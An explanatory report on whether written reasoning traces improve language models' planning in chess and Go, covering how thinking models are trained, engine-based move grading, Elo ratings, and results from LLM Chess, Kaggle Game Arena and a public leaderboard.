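# Extended reasoning and strategic planning in language models: the evidence from chess and Go

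## What would it mean for written reasoning to improve planning in a board game?

A large language model is a computer program that, after training on a vast body of writing, answers a question by producing the text likely to come next. Since late 2024, many developers have also trained models to write at length before they answer. A model may write thousands of words of working on a mathematics problem, then give a single number as its answer. This working is called the reasoning trace, or trace. A thinking model is one trained to write a long trace first, or one with that mode switched on. A non-thinking model answers immediately or after only brief text.

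Written reasoning has raised language models' scores in mathematics and programming by wide margins. It is harder to establish whether it also improves planning, since most tasks that call for planning lack an exact standard of success. Chess and Go have one because their rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and engines (programs built to play one game) outplay every human and can grade each move. Language models have revived the use of chess as a test of machine thinking, a practice older than the term "artificial intelligence" (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025, *ChessQA*).

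### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) formally describes how it generates them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model picks one (in the simplest case the most probable), adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Each run is a forward pass through a fixed stack of layers. Each added token, whether in the trace or the answer, becomes part of the input to every later pass.

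Many current models can work with or without a reasoning trace. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes how the two modes differ. In thinking mode, the model writes its trace between an opening and a closing marker. In non-thinking mode, the prompt already contains both markers with nothing between them, and the model goes straight to the answer. The network's parameters are the same in both modes, so researchers can run a clean experiment in which one network plays the same game with and without a trace.

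Comparing a model's thinking and non-thinking modes doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of written reasoning, though. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that further training in the non-thinking mode moves such models towards their thinking mode, in the text they write and in their internal activations. Much of the gain from that training comes from the reasoning behaviour carried over from the thinking mode. So anyone who compares the two modes ought to check how much the "non-thinking" player writes.

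### How developers train a thinking model

At first, researchers asked for intermediate steps with prompts such as "Let's think step by step". Training came later, and usually involves generating several attempts at a problem, checking them against something outside the model, and making the successful ones more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces each of these ideas to work that preceded thinking models.

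The best-known public account comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its researchers started from a model without special reasoning training and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code against tests, and gave a reward for correctness and another for placing the trace between the right markers. Each attempt then received a score relative to its group:

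A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 attempts have the correct format and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the high-scoring attempts more probable and those in the others less probable, within limits on how far one update can change the network. When all the attempts are right or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal.

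Although nobody graded the reasoning itself, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run. The reasoning traces also grew longer and contained more checking and more exploration of alternatives. DeepSeek-AI attributes the added length solely to the model's own adaptation. That seems a little strong, since the researchers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens partway through, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

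The experimental model's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released version, the company added examples of conversational reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. The wording of a trace therefore partly reflects what readers want, which matters to anyone treating it as a record of the model's reasoning. Unless a developer trains a model on chess directly, its skill at planning chess moves would have to carry over from other kinds of problem.

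### Why writing might help

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence, each using the result of the one before. Some problems require more steps than that, and working on many parts at once can't replace them.

Li and colleagues prove that, without written steps, a transformer (the network design behind most language models) of fixed depth and numerical precision can solve only problems that very shallow, highly parallel circuits can solve. With T written steps, it can carry out any computation that a circuit of T logic gates can. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model still can't solve any problems outside the original class. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Without written steps, shallow networks could do addition with a fixed modulus, which a computer can do in parallel.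 On three tasks believed to be inherently serial, such as repeatedly rearranging a set of objects, shallow networks succeeded when they used written steps, while networks without them needed great depth or failed altogether.

In theory, written reasoning has two benefits. It gives the model more computation, since every token requires another pass, and it stores intermediate results. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each intermediate token as a kind of recurrent state, a result that later passes can use. A chess player who writes "after the exchange, Black's rook stands on d8" doesn't have to work that out again.

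*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that working out a chess position from a list of moves is as hard as composing rearrangements of five objects. Researchers widely conjecture that a transformer of fixed depth cannot do this for lists of any length, whereas one that writes out intermediate results can. The proof concerns arbitrarily long lists and a specially constructed starting position, and real games are short. Still, the difficulty also appears in practice, at least for small networks. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) used 10 million real games to train networks to give the exact board after a sequence of moves. At roughly 3 and 8 million parameters, the transformer fell well behind recurrent networks, which update a stored state move by move.

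How much of this holds for full-sized language models has to be tested. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, gave three ordinary models five sets of test questions, once with room for little more than the answer and once with room for written steps. The steps added 54 to 68 percentage points on multi-step mathematics, but only 0 to 4.6 points on two sets of mostly factual or general-knowledge questions. On programming, the largest model gained 23.2 points and one of the smaller ones lost 28.7. The theorem that inspired the test guarantees failure only for prompts far longer than any machine could hold, so the results fit the theory without confirming it. If the pattern carries over to chess, written steps should help most in positions that require calculation and least where the right move is familiar.

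### Planning, and two questions about it

Planning in a game means proposing candidate moves, foreseeing the replies, judging the resulting positions, and revising the choice accordingly. Suppose White considers capturing a knight with the queen, then sees that Black can recapture with a pawn. White would lose a queen, worth about nine pawns, for a knight, worth about three, so White rejects the capture and looks for another move. Search is the part of this process that examines moves, replies and the resulting positions before a choice. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) divides the process into nine stages, but these four activities are the core of it.

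One can test whether a reasoning trace improves a model's moves by having the model play with and without a trace, or with short and long traces, and grading the moves with an engine. Those grades can't show whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the move. Evidence of faithfulness has to concern that computation, such as whether the move changes when someone alters the trace, or what happens inside the network.

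A yes to the first question does not imply a yes to the second. Ciancarini and Pareschi make this distinction even for models that write nothing, because a strong move may come from recognizing a pattern without considering alternatives. The problem remains when a model writes a trace. Training of the kind described above rewards the final answer, so a trace that leads to good answers for reasons unconnected with its wording receives the same reward as a faithful one. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that worked examples in a prompt can help a model even when their reasoning is wrong, which suggests that part of the benefit comes simply from writing steps. The extra computation may help whatever the words mean. By contrast, a result stored in the trace helps only if later passes use it.

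Validity is separate from both the quality of the move and the faithfulness of the trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines whether the trace is a valid derivation of the answer, meaning that its steps lead to that answer. A trace that recommends the best move but supports it with a variation in which a bishop jumps over a pawn has the right answer and an invalid derivation. If a model has in effect already settled on a move and then composes a flawless variation around it, the derivation is valid but not faithful. An engine can expose the illegal bishop move, but it can't show whether the model settled on its move before composing the variation.

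### Chess and Go as text

In chess, two players move pieces on an 8 × 8 board, and a player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that it cannot escape. In Go, two players place stones on the intersections of a much larger grid, usually 19 × 19. Stones stay where they are placed unless the opponent captures them by surrounding them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

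A language model usually receives the game as text. For chess the standard way to write a single position is Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN. After White opens by advancing the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares, the FEN is:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/6P1/8/PPPPPP1P/RNBQKBNR b KQkq - 0 1`

The string describes the board row by row, starting from Black's side, with a slash between rows. Lower-case letters stand for Black's pieces, capitals for White's, and digits for the number of empty squares, so "6P1" means six empty squares, a white pawn and one more empty square. The letter "b" means it is Black's move. The remaining fields give the castling rights, any square open to en passant (a special pawn capture), a count used for a drawing rule, and the move number.

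The alternative is a list of the moves so far. In UCI, the notation that engines use, the opening move above is "g2g4", the starting square followed by the destination square. Human players prefer a shorter form, such as "Nf3" for a knight moving to f3, though the exact spelling can depend on the position. A model given a move list must work out the board for itself, which is hard in theory, while a FEN gives it the board directly. For Go, an experimenter can likewise supply a list of coordinates or a grid drawn in characters.

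The way the board is presented can affect a model's score. In *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's thinking model o4-mini played 30 games in each format against an opponent that moved at random. Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how long a thinking model reasons. At low effort, o4-mini scored 73.3% when it could call up a board drawn in chess symbols and 95.0% when the board came as a FEN. A model that is wrong about the position will also attempt illegal moves, so many studies report a legal-move rate, the share of attempted moves that the rules allow.

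### How engines judge a move

An engine combines search, which looks ahead to find positions worth evaluating, with evaluation, which assigns a number to a position. Suppose White has two moves. After move A, Black's best reply leaves White half a pawn ahead. After move B, a careless reply leaves White three pawns ahead, but a good one leaves White two pawns behind. The engine assumes Black will find the good reply, so it values B at minus two and prefers A. A real engine applies this rule over many plies (a ply is one move by one side). The resulting line of best play for both sides is called the principal variation.

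Examining every sequence of moves soon becomes impossible. If each side always has 30 legal moves, there are 810,000 sequences of four plies. Engines therefore search selectively. DeepMind's AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate who will win, and these outputs guide a tree search. KataGo, the engine usually used to evaluate moves in studies of Go, works similarly. Stockfish, the usual choice for chess, combines a fast neural evaluation with a very deep search. A language model has no such search built in, so any looking ahead must happen in the reasoning trace or inside the model's layers.

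Chess engines give evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +300 originally meant an advantage worth three pawns. Evaluations have since become less closely tied to material. According to *Interpretation of the Stockfish evaluation*, a page of the engine's documentation, +100 now means a 50% chance of winning, while 0 means equal chances and almost certainly a draw.

Even so, a loss of 300 centipawns can be a disaster or a trifle, depending on the position. Lichess, a free chess website, therefore converts centipawns into a winning chance:

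Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

A level position gives a win percentage of 50%, +100 gives about 59% and +300 about 75%. According to the Lichess user post *This is how much ELO you are losing in the opening*, these figures come from a curve based on 75,000 positions in games between human players rated 2300 or more. A player who drops from +300 to level loses about 25 percentage points. A player who drops from +900 to +600 also loses 300 centipawns, but only about 6 percentage points, because the game is nearly won either way.

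Kolasani and colleagues classify bad moves by this loss: 10 points or more is an inaccuracy, 20 or more is a mistake, and 30 or more is a blunder. By these cutoffs, the slip from +300 to level is a mistake. A blunder from a level position requires a loss of about 377 centipawns.

Kolasani and colleagues took their cutoffs of 30, 20 and 10 percentage points from Lichess, but the site itself is probably stricter. Lichess describes the loss of 300 centipawns from an equal position, which lowers the winning chance by the same 25 points, as "a major blunder". A forum thread, *What is the difference between blunders, mistakes and inaccuracies in chess mean?*, quotes an older version of the site's code, where the cutoffs are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1, so a drop of 0.3 is only 15 percentage points. Users in a later thread, *What Constitutes an Inaccuracy?*, read the same numbers as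 30, 20 and 10 points, as Kolasani and colleagues do. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), a study of human chess errors, counts any loss of 10 points or more as a blunder. Blunder rates from two papers are comparable only if the cutoffs match. They can also understate the errors of a player who is already losing, because someone with a 20% winning chance doesn't have 30 points left to lose.

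### What a rating means

Grading moves tells us about single decisions. For strength over whole games, chess uses the Elo rating, which predicts a player's expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

The predicted score is 0.5 for players with equal ratings, about 0.76 for a player with a 200-point lead and about 0.91 for one with a 400-point lead. To rate a model, researchers have it play an engine whose rating they treat as known, then use the formula to find the rating at which the model's predicted score equals its actual score. A model that scores 75% against an opponent rated 250 gets a rating of about 441. After 30 games, the 95% margin of error on that rating is around 144 points either way, so small differences between models are often not meaningful.

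The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every player in a group changes none of its predictions. Ratings therefore have no fixed zero, and the pool of opponents determines where zero falls. Kolasani and colleagues anchor their ratings to an engine named Dragon 1, whose makers estimate that its lowest level plays like someone rated 250 on chess.com, with each further level adding 125 points. On this scale, the average chess.com user is rated 611 and a player who moves at random is rated −122. A rating of 700 from another website, a chess federation or a tournament among language models has a different anchor, so the difference between it and a rating on this scale is meaningless unless the same players have competed in both pools.

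Even within one pool, a model's estimated rating can depend on which opponent it plays. OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, scored 71.9% against Dragon's level 5, rated 750, and 3.0% against level 10, rated 1375. The formula gives o3 a rating of about 913 from the first result and about 771 from the second. Chance may explain part of the gap, but Dragon's levels may also not be evenly spaced for an opponent that makes different kinds of errors from a human.

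## Do thinking models play better chess than non-thinking models?

Thinking models play much better than non-thinking models in direct comparisons. In the broadest comparison, Kolasani and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 language models play against an opponent that picked its moves at random, which anyone who knows how to force checkmate should beat. Most of the thinking models scored above 50%, and none of the non-thinking models did. It is harder to say how much of that difference comes from the thinking itself, because the two groups contain different models.

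### Games against a random mover

For each move, the program that runs the game opens a new conversation and offers the model three actions: request a diagram of the board in chess symbols, request a list of legal moves, or make a move by naming the starting and destination squares, as in "e7e5". The program gives no record of earlier moves, so the model has to evaluate each position from the board alone, as an engine can. A model loses if it spends ten turns of conversation without moving or gives three invalid replies on a single move. The game is a draw if it is unfinished after 100 moves by each side.

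Each model played 30 games as Black. On average, the games ended like this:

| Result for the model | Thinking models | Non-thinking models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drawn | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost through instruction errors | 24.4% | 71.9% |

OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, was the only model to win every game, and it needed about 20 moves on average. The best non-thinking model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, drew 29 games and lost one, for a score of about 48%. It earned that score by making legal moves until its games approached or reached the 100-move limit, without ever forcing a win.

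Kolasani and colleagues say the instruction-error averages in the table cover the 44 models that scored above zero. But their fuller results for the same 44 models, which include extra games for many of them, work out at about 9% for thinking models and 41% for non-thinking ones. The published averages fit only if they also include the 35 models that scored nothing, many of them small or old, which lost every game through instruction errors. Without those 35, the average win rate rises to about 53% for thinking models and about 1% for non-thinking ones. The gap in wins remains, but the gap in instruction errors shrinks considerably in percentage points.

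### Errors of format and errors of chess

An instruction error may have nothing to do with chess. Across 76 models, the program found no valid action in about 123 replies per 1,000 moves, while about 75 asked for an illegal move. The replies without a valid action were in the wrong form, and many were long and never named an action. Illegal moves are a little more related to chess, though some models chose one even when the conversation already included the list of legal moves.

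Comparing only models that never lost a game to an instruction error removes the effect of formatting. In the fuller results, seven non-thinking models meet that condition, including GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and two versions of GPT-4o, and together they won 4 of 330 games. Five thinking models also meet it, at ten settings of reasoning effort in all, and they won 373 of 580. The non-thinking models could follow the protocol, but they almost never managed the several coordinated moves needed to checkmate an opponent that moved at random. This seems to me much better evidence about planning than the headline averages.

 

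The quality of individual moves also suggests that thinking models play better chess. Kolasani and colleagues graded every move by three players, using Stockfish and the winning-chance cutoffs described earlier. GPT-4.1 mini, the non-thinking model, blundered on 31.3% of its moves and played Stockfish's first choice on 4.1%. For o4-mini, a thinking model, these figures were 11.2% and 10.8% at low effort, and 4.2% and 19.5% at medium effort. Each player faced only the positions that arose in its own games, so the rates don't compare moves in the same positions. The grading can also overlook a missed forced mate, because it treats the mate as an advantage of 1,000 centipawns, or a winning chance of 97.5%. A model that misses the mate but stays a queen ahead, at 900 centipawns, loses about one percentage point, which is too little to count even as an inaccuracy.

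### Games against an engine

Beating an opponent that moves at random is weak evidence of strength, so the strongest models then played Dragon, the engine whose levels anchor the benchmark's ratings. OpenAI's o3 at low effort had the highest rating, about 758, somewhat above the average chess.com user's. That figure includes 35 points added because the models always played Black.

A single rating describes o3's results rather badly, and not only because of the mismatch between levels 5 and 10 described earlier. With a rating of 758, o3 should have scored about 94% against Dragon's lowest level, but it scored 81.8%. Its score was only about 10 percentage points lower against level 5, although the engine's nominal rating was 500 points higher. At high effort, Grok 3 Mini, a thinking model from xAI, followed the rating formula more closely, falling from 51.5% at level 1 to 25.0% at level 5.

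Timeouts also complicate the comparison. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's models sometimes failed to answer within ten minutes, and o4-mini did so in 6 of 33 games at level 1. Kolasani and colleagues write that they counted such games as losses, but the game totals beside the scores leave them out. With the timeouts counted as losses, o4-mini's high-effort score at level 1 drops from 61.1% to 50%, slightly below its 53.8% at medium effort. Even with an hour allowed, 4 of 6 games ended in a timeout.

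All eight entrants in the engine games were thinking models, run at various effort settings, so the ratings don't measure the gap between thinking and non-thinking play. The ratings are also out of date. By September 2025, Saplin's *Can LLMs Play Chess?* reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player.

### More effort, more calls, different tools

Raising the reasoning effort improved results against the random mover for every model that Kolasani and colleagues tested at more than one setting. In the fuller results, o4-mini scored 70.9% at low effort, 84.3% at medium and 96.1% at high, while its output grew from about 680 tokens per move to 2,160 and then 5,700. Grok 3 Mini went from 58.7% at low effort to 86.4% at high. The o3 model had little room to improve, since it already scored 96.3% at low effort.

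Spending the computation on parallel calls worked less well. Three or five copies of o4-mini at low effort each proposed a reply, and one copy at medium effort read the proposals and answered. Against Dragon's lowest level, this setup did slightly better than o4-mini at medium effort alone with three proposers and slightly worse with five, but the differences are too small to show which is better. When the team gave the final answer to a low-effort copy instead, it commented on the quality of the proposals and never made a move.

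DeepSeek-R1 on its own scored 32.3% against the random mover, largely because it kept losing games to instruction errors. Kolasani and colleagues then put it in a mixed group, where it was one of three proposers and a non-thinking model from the GPT-4.1 family wrote the final reply. The score rose to 62.9%, and every game reached a natural end. The same setup raised Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 41.9% to 78.9%. Groups made up entirely of non-thinking models also finished all their games, but won none of them. In the mixed groups, the GPT-4.1 model supplied the ability to follow instructions, and the thinking model presumably supplied most of the chess ability.

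The team also changed what the model could see and do, in 30 games per setting, with o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini both at low effort:

| Setting | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: three actions, board in chess symbols | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Both in the prompt, moving the only action | 71.7% | 96.7% |
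| Board drawn in plain letters | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| Board as FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Model plays White | 78.3% | 83.3% |
| Earlier moves listed | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Earlier moves listed, moving the only action | 66.7% | 95.0% |
| No list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |

In the last row, removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score by 25 points from the standard setting but raised o4-mini's by 13. The main text suggests that some models may do better with "their own internal reasoning processes", but an appendix shows that the board format also changed. A diagram in chess symbols doesn't show castling rights or en passant, so without the list a model couldn't have known every legal move. The team therefore gave both models the board as FEN in this setting. The proper comparison is with the FEN row, where o4-mini scored 95.0%. Without the list it scored about 8 points lower,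 equivalent to two and a half games in 30, which could be chance. Grok 3 Mini scored about 27 points lower. The list helped Grok 3 Mini a great deal and o4-mini little or not at all, and there is no sign that removing it improved either model's play.

Listing the earlier moves reduced blunders, but the scores mostly don't reflect this. o4-mini's score rose by only about 3 points, while its blunder rate fell from 11.2% to 1.6%. Grok 3 Mini's blunder rate fell from 9.1% to 3.5%. Against an opponent this weak, a model can apparently blunder often and still get much the same result.

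The contents of the prompt can affect scores enough to matter when comparing models. Putting the board and the legal moves in the prompt raised o4-mini's score by 23 points at the same effort setting, about as much as raising its effort from low to high. A model that scores poorly in the standard setting may therefore be weak at chess, or it may be bad at asking for the information it needs.

### Kaggle Game Arena

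In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, opened Game Arena, a public site where language models play games against each other. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) lists the eight models in the opening knockout event: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek R1, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, each match had up to four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced.

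These conditions were harsher than those of LLM Chess. A model forfeited the game if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts (Chessdom, *AI models chess rating list published*, 2025; Pinhata, *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, 2025). It also had no tools. All four quarter-finals finished 4–0. Kimi K2 forfeited all its games against o3, each within eight moves. It played sensibly while the moves followed known opening theory, but then got the positions of pieces wrong or moved them illegally. Pinhata describes a similar decline in the match between DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, where good opening moves gave way to a run of blunders. Even when winning with two queens and a 32-point material advantage, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave pieces away before it delivered mate.

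The winner was o3, which won all three of its matches 4–0, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. It beat Grok 4 in the final, though Grok had looked the strongest player on the first day. The BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* reported that Grok repeatedly lost its queen in the final. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o4-mini 3.5–0.5 for third place, according to *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*. Grok's reversal shows that a four-game match is weak evidence of how well a model plays.

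The organisers planned to rank the models with a separate table, not the knockout. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* described a table in which every model would play every other more than a hundred times. The first table used at least 40 games per pairing, and Chessdom gives estimated human ratings from it of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. Kolasani and colleagues had rated o3 at 758, but they ran it at low effort and anchored their scale differently, so the difference of about 900 points doesn't measure an improvement.

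By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had taken the top two places in the table, according to Kelly (2026) in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, who reported a large gain over the Gemini 2.5 generation. Kelly also pointed to strategic ideas in the models' displayed thoughts, but this is a claim about their reasoning traces rather than their results.

Game Arena calculates its chess ratings with the Bradley–Terry method, as *Game Arena* (2026) explains in setting out the platform's design. The method fits all the ratings at once, choosing the set that makes the observed results most probable. The newest standings, in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), date from November 2026 and cover 39 models. These are the top eleven, with the average number of tokens and the average cost for each turn:

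| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Tokens per turn | Cost per turn (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | 1608–1687 | 16,255 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1459 | 1422–1496 | 11,455 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 1400–1467 | 6,684 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1399 | 1352–1438 | 3,436 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1372 | 1334–1406 | 2,993 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1343 | 1297–1380 | 4,032 | 3.4 |
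| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1315 | 1276–1347 | 9,176 | 10.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | 1275–1352 | 2,231 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1245 | 1206–1281 | 13,786 | 40.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1235 | 1193–1268 | 5,494 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1226 | 1183–1267 | 5,821 | 2.1 |

The scale sets the weakest of the 39 models at zero, so the ratings don't measure how the models would do against people, and Gemini 4 Carbon's 1648 can't be compared with the 1686 once estimated for o3. Carbon's lead of 188 points over Gemini 3.8 Flash predicts that it would score about 75% against Flash. The models in the next two places are too close to rank.

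Models that produce longer output don't reliably rank higher. The leader uses the most tokens, but GPT-5.5 uses the second most and ranks ninth. Claude Fable 5.2 uses less than a sixth as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and ranks above it. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between tokens and rating is only about 0.27. Extra reasoning could still help any individual model, since a strong model may use fewer tokens to find a good move than a weak model uses to find a poor one.

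### What separates the two groups besides thinking

Kolasani and colleagues counted a model as thinking if its developer advertised it that way. The two groups also differ in many other ways. The non-thinking group includes models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, both from 2023, and small models that the team ran in compressed form on a single consumer graphics card. OpenAI's earliest thinking model in the study, o1-preview, is from September 2024. Newer models with more and better training would probably play better chess even if their reasoning traces didn't help, so the difference between 45.4% and 0.7% can't be used to estimate how much thinking adds.

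OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a non-thinking model, and o4-mini, a thinking model, two days apart in April 2025. GPT-4.1 won 1 of 80 games against the random mover, while o4-mini won 32 of 74 even at low effort. GPT-4.5, introduced that February as OpenAI's largest chat model, won none of 44. Age and size therefore don't explain the whole gap. Differences in what the models were trained on might explain some of it, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much chess was in each model's training data.

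General ability is another rival explanation. Kolasani and colleagues compared the chess ratings of seven thinking models with their scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, and found a correlation of 0.69. With so few models, the correlation is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09). If it holds up, it would suggest that chess draws on abilities that also help with programming. It would not show whether a model gains those abilities by writing a trace or already has them from training.

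Generating many tokens does not guarantee a good score either. QwQ-32B, an open thinking model from Alibaba, produced more than 8,000 tokens per move but scored zero because it broke the protocol in every game. Its score may understate how well it played, as DeepSeek-R1's did.

Game Arena has the same limits as evidence about thinking, and so does the tournament that Liu, He and colleagues ran in *ChessArena*, insofar as it sets one model against another. These contests show which model plays best under given conditions. But Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 differ in their developer, their training and the length of their reasoning, so when Gemini wins, we can't tell how much each difference contributed. Every model in the November top eleven also averages more than 2,000 tokens per turn, so there is no obvious non-thinking player near the top to compare them with.

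Only one pair of entries in LLM Chess comes close to isolating the effect of the reasoning trace. Kolasani and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off. With thinking on, it won 9 of 37 games, drew the rest and scored 62.2%. With thinking off, it won 2 of 42, lost 10 (half of them through instruction errors) and scored 40.5%. Training data, size and release date can't explain the difference, because they were the same in both cases. Thinking helped, but the gain was small compared with the gap between the averages for thinking and non-thinking models. Even with thinking on, Claude failed to beat an opponent that moved at random in about three-quarters of its games. Claude also wrote about 260 tokens per move with thinking off, compared with 670 with it on, so the experiment compares more writing with less, not with none.

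## What happens when the same model thinks for longer?

LLM Chess compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet at only two thinking settings, against an opponent that moved at random. A public leaderboard now rates more than 30 models at two or more settings each, against opponents ranging from a random mover to a fairly strong engine. Longer thinking usually raises a model's rating there, in a few cases by about 1,000 points or more. But some models show no detectable gain, and others stop improving after the first increase in thinking.

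### How the leaderboard rates a model

On each turn the model receives the position as a FEN string and as a board drawn in characters, along with the moves so far and any earlier reasoning it gave, but no list of legal moves. It must reply with a single move in UCI notation. After an illegal move it may try once more, and a second illegal move loses the game. Because the prompt includes earlier reasoning, a thinking model may be able to carry a plan from one move to the next, and part of any gain could come from that memory.

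The ratings come from Glicko-2, a system related to Elo that also tracks each rating's uncertainty, called the rating deviation. The deviation shrinks as a player completes more games, and the 95% interval extends about two deviations either side of the rating. The operator fixes the ratings of a few anchor players to tie the scale to the Lichess ratings of human players in slow games. Two of the anchors are Maia engines, neural networks that imitate people of a given skill, fixed at 1628 and 1816. Eubos, a conventional chess engine that searches ahead, is fixed at 2357, and the random mover at 400.

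The random mover's rating of 400 is a convention, since Lichess allows no lower rating. If a random mover is weaker than that, the gap between a poor setting and a good one is probably larger than the ratings imply. Many of the models also fall between 400 and 1628, where there is no anchor, so their ratings depend on games against each other and against anchors far above or below them.

A model rated under 400 does not necessarily choose worse moves than the random mover. The random mover always plays legally, and it won 1,458 of its 2,003 games, which is hard to explain unless many of its opponents forfeited.

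### Large gains and uncertain ones

These pairs show the leaderboard as it stood on 15 November 2026. The costs are averages per game.

| Model and setting | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no thinking | 487 | 373 to 600 | 59 | $0.21 |
| GPT-5.1, high | 1430 | 1277 to 1582 | 39 | $3.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no thinking | 175 | 26 to 324 | 30 | $0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 1010 | 657 to 1364 | 17 | $4.10 |
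| GPT-5.2, no thinking | 645 | 534 to 757 | 68 | $0.89 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 1072 | 882 to 1261 | 62 | $1.34 |
| GLM-4.6, no thinking | −296 | −385 to −208 | 269 | $0.01 |
| GLM-4.6, thinking | −226 | −386 to −66 | 45 | $0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 107 | 19 to 196 | 201 | $0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 157 | −253 to 568 | 6 | $3.33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | −83 | −171 to 5 | 208 | $0.02 |
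| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | −80 | −622 to 462 | 6 | $2.20 |

GPT-5.1 gained 943 points from no thinking to high effort. The Elo formula predicts that the high-effort version would score 99.6% against the version without thinking. Even at the nearest ends of the two rating intervals, 600 and 1277, the predicted score is 98%. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 835 points. That gain is real, but its size is very uncertain because the model played only 17 games at high effort. The margin is about 385 points either way, treating the two ratings as independent.

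GPT-5.2 gained 427 points, less than half as much as GPT-5.1. This may be because GPT-5.2 wrote a good deal even with its thinking mode off, which would make its two settings fairly similar. With thinking off, GPT-5.2 still cost two-thirds as much as it did at high effort, while GPT-5.1 cost only about a fifteenth as much.

The two Sonnet models show almost no change, but this is weak evidence about the effect of thinking because each lost all six of its games in thinking mode. Losing every game can show that a player is weaker than its opponents, but not by how much. Four other entries on the leaderboard, which played between one and five games each without a win or draw, have exactly the same rating of −48 and the same interval. With so few games, the rating depends mostly on the rating system's assumptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did gain from thinking in LLM Chess, where it played more games.

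GLM-4.6, an open Chinese model, provides better evidence of a small effect, because its thinking version played 45 games. That version gained 70 points, with a margin of error of about 183, so the results fit anything from a loss of about 110 points to a gain of about 250. Each game cost only slightly more than twice as much with thinking, so the model may not have thought for very long.

### Ladders that don't rise steadily

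Several models have ratings at three or more levels of effort, which show at which levels the gains occur. Each cell gives the rating, its 95% margin and the number of games in brackets.

| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 103 ± 192 (20) | 523 ± 108 (47) | 464 ± 116 (41) | 378 ± 120 (38) | 501 ± 142 (55) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1225 ± 190 (23) | 1507 ± 197 (21) | 1587 ± 171 (23) | 1495 ± 202 (17) |
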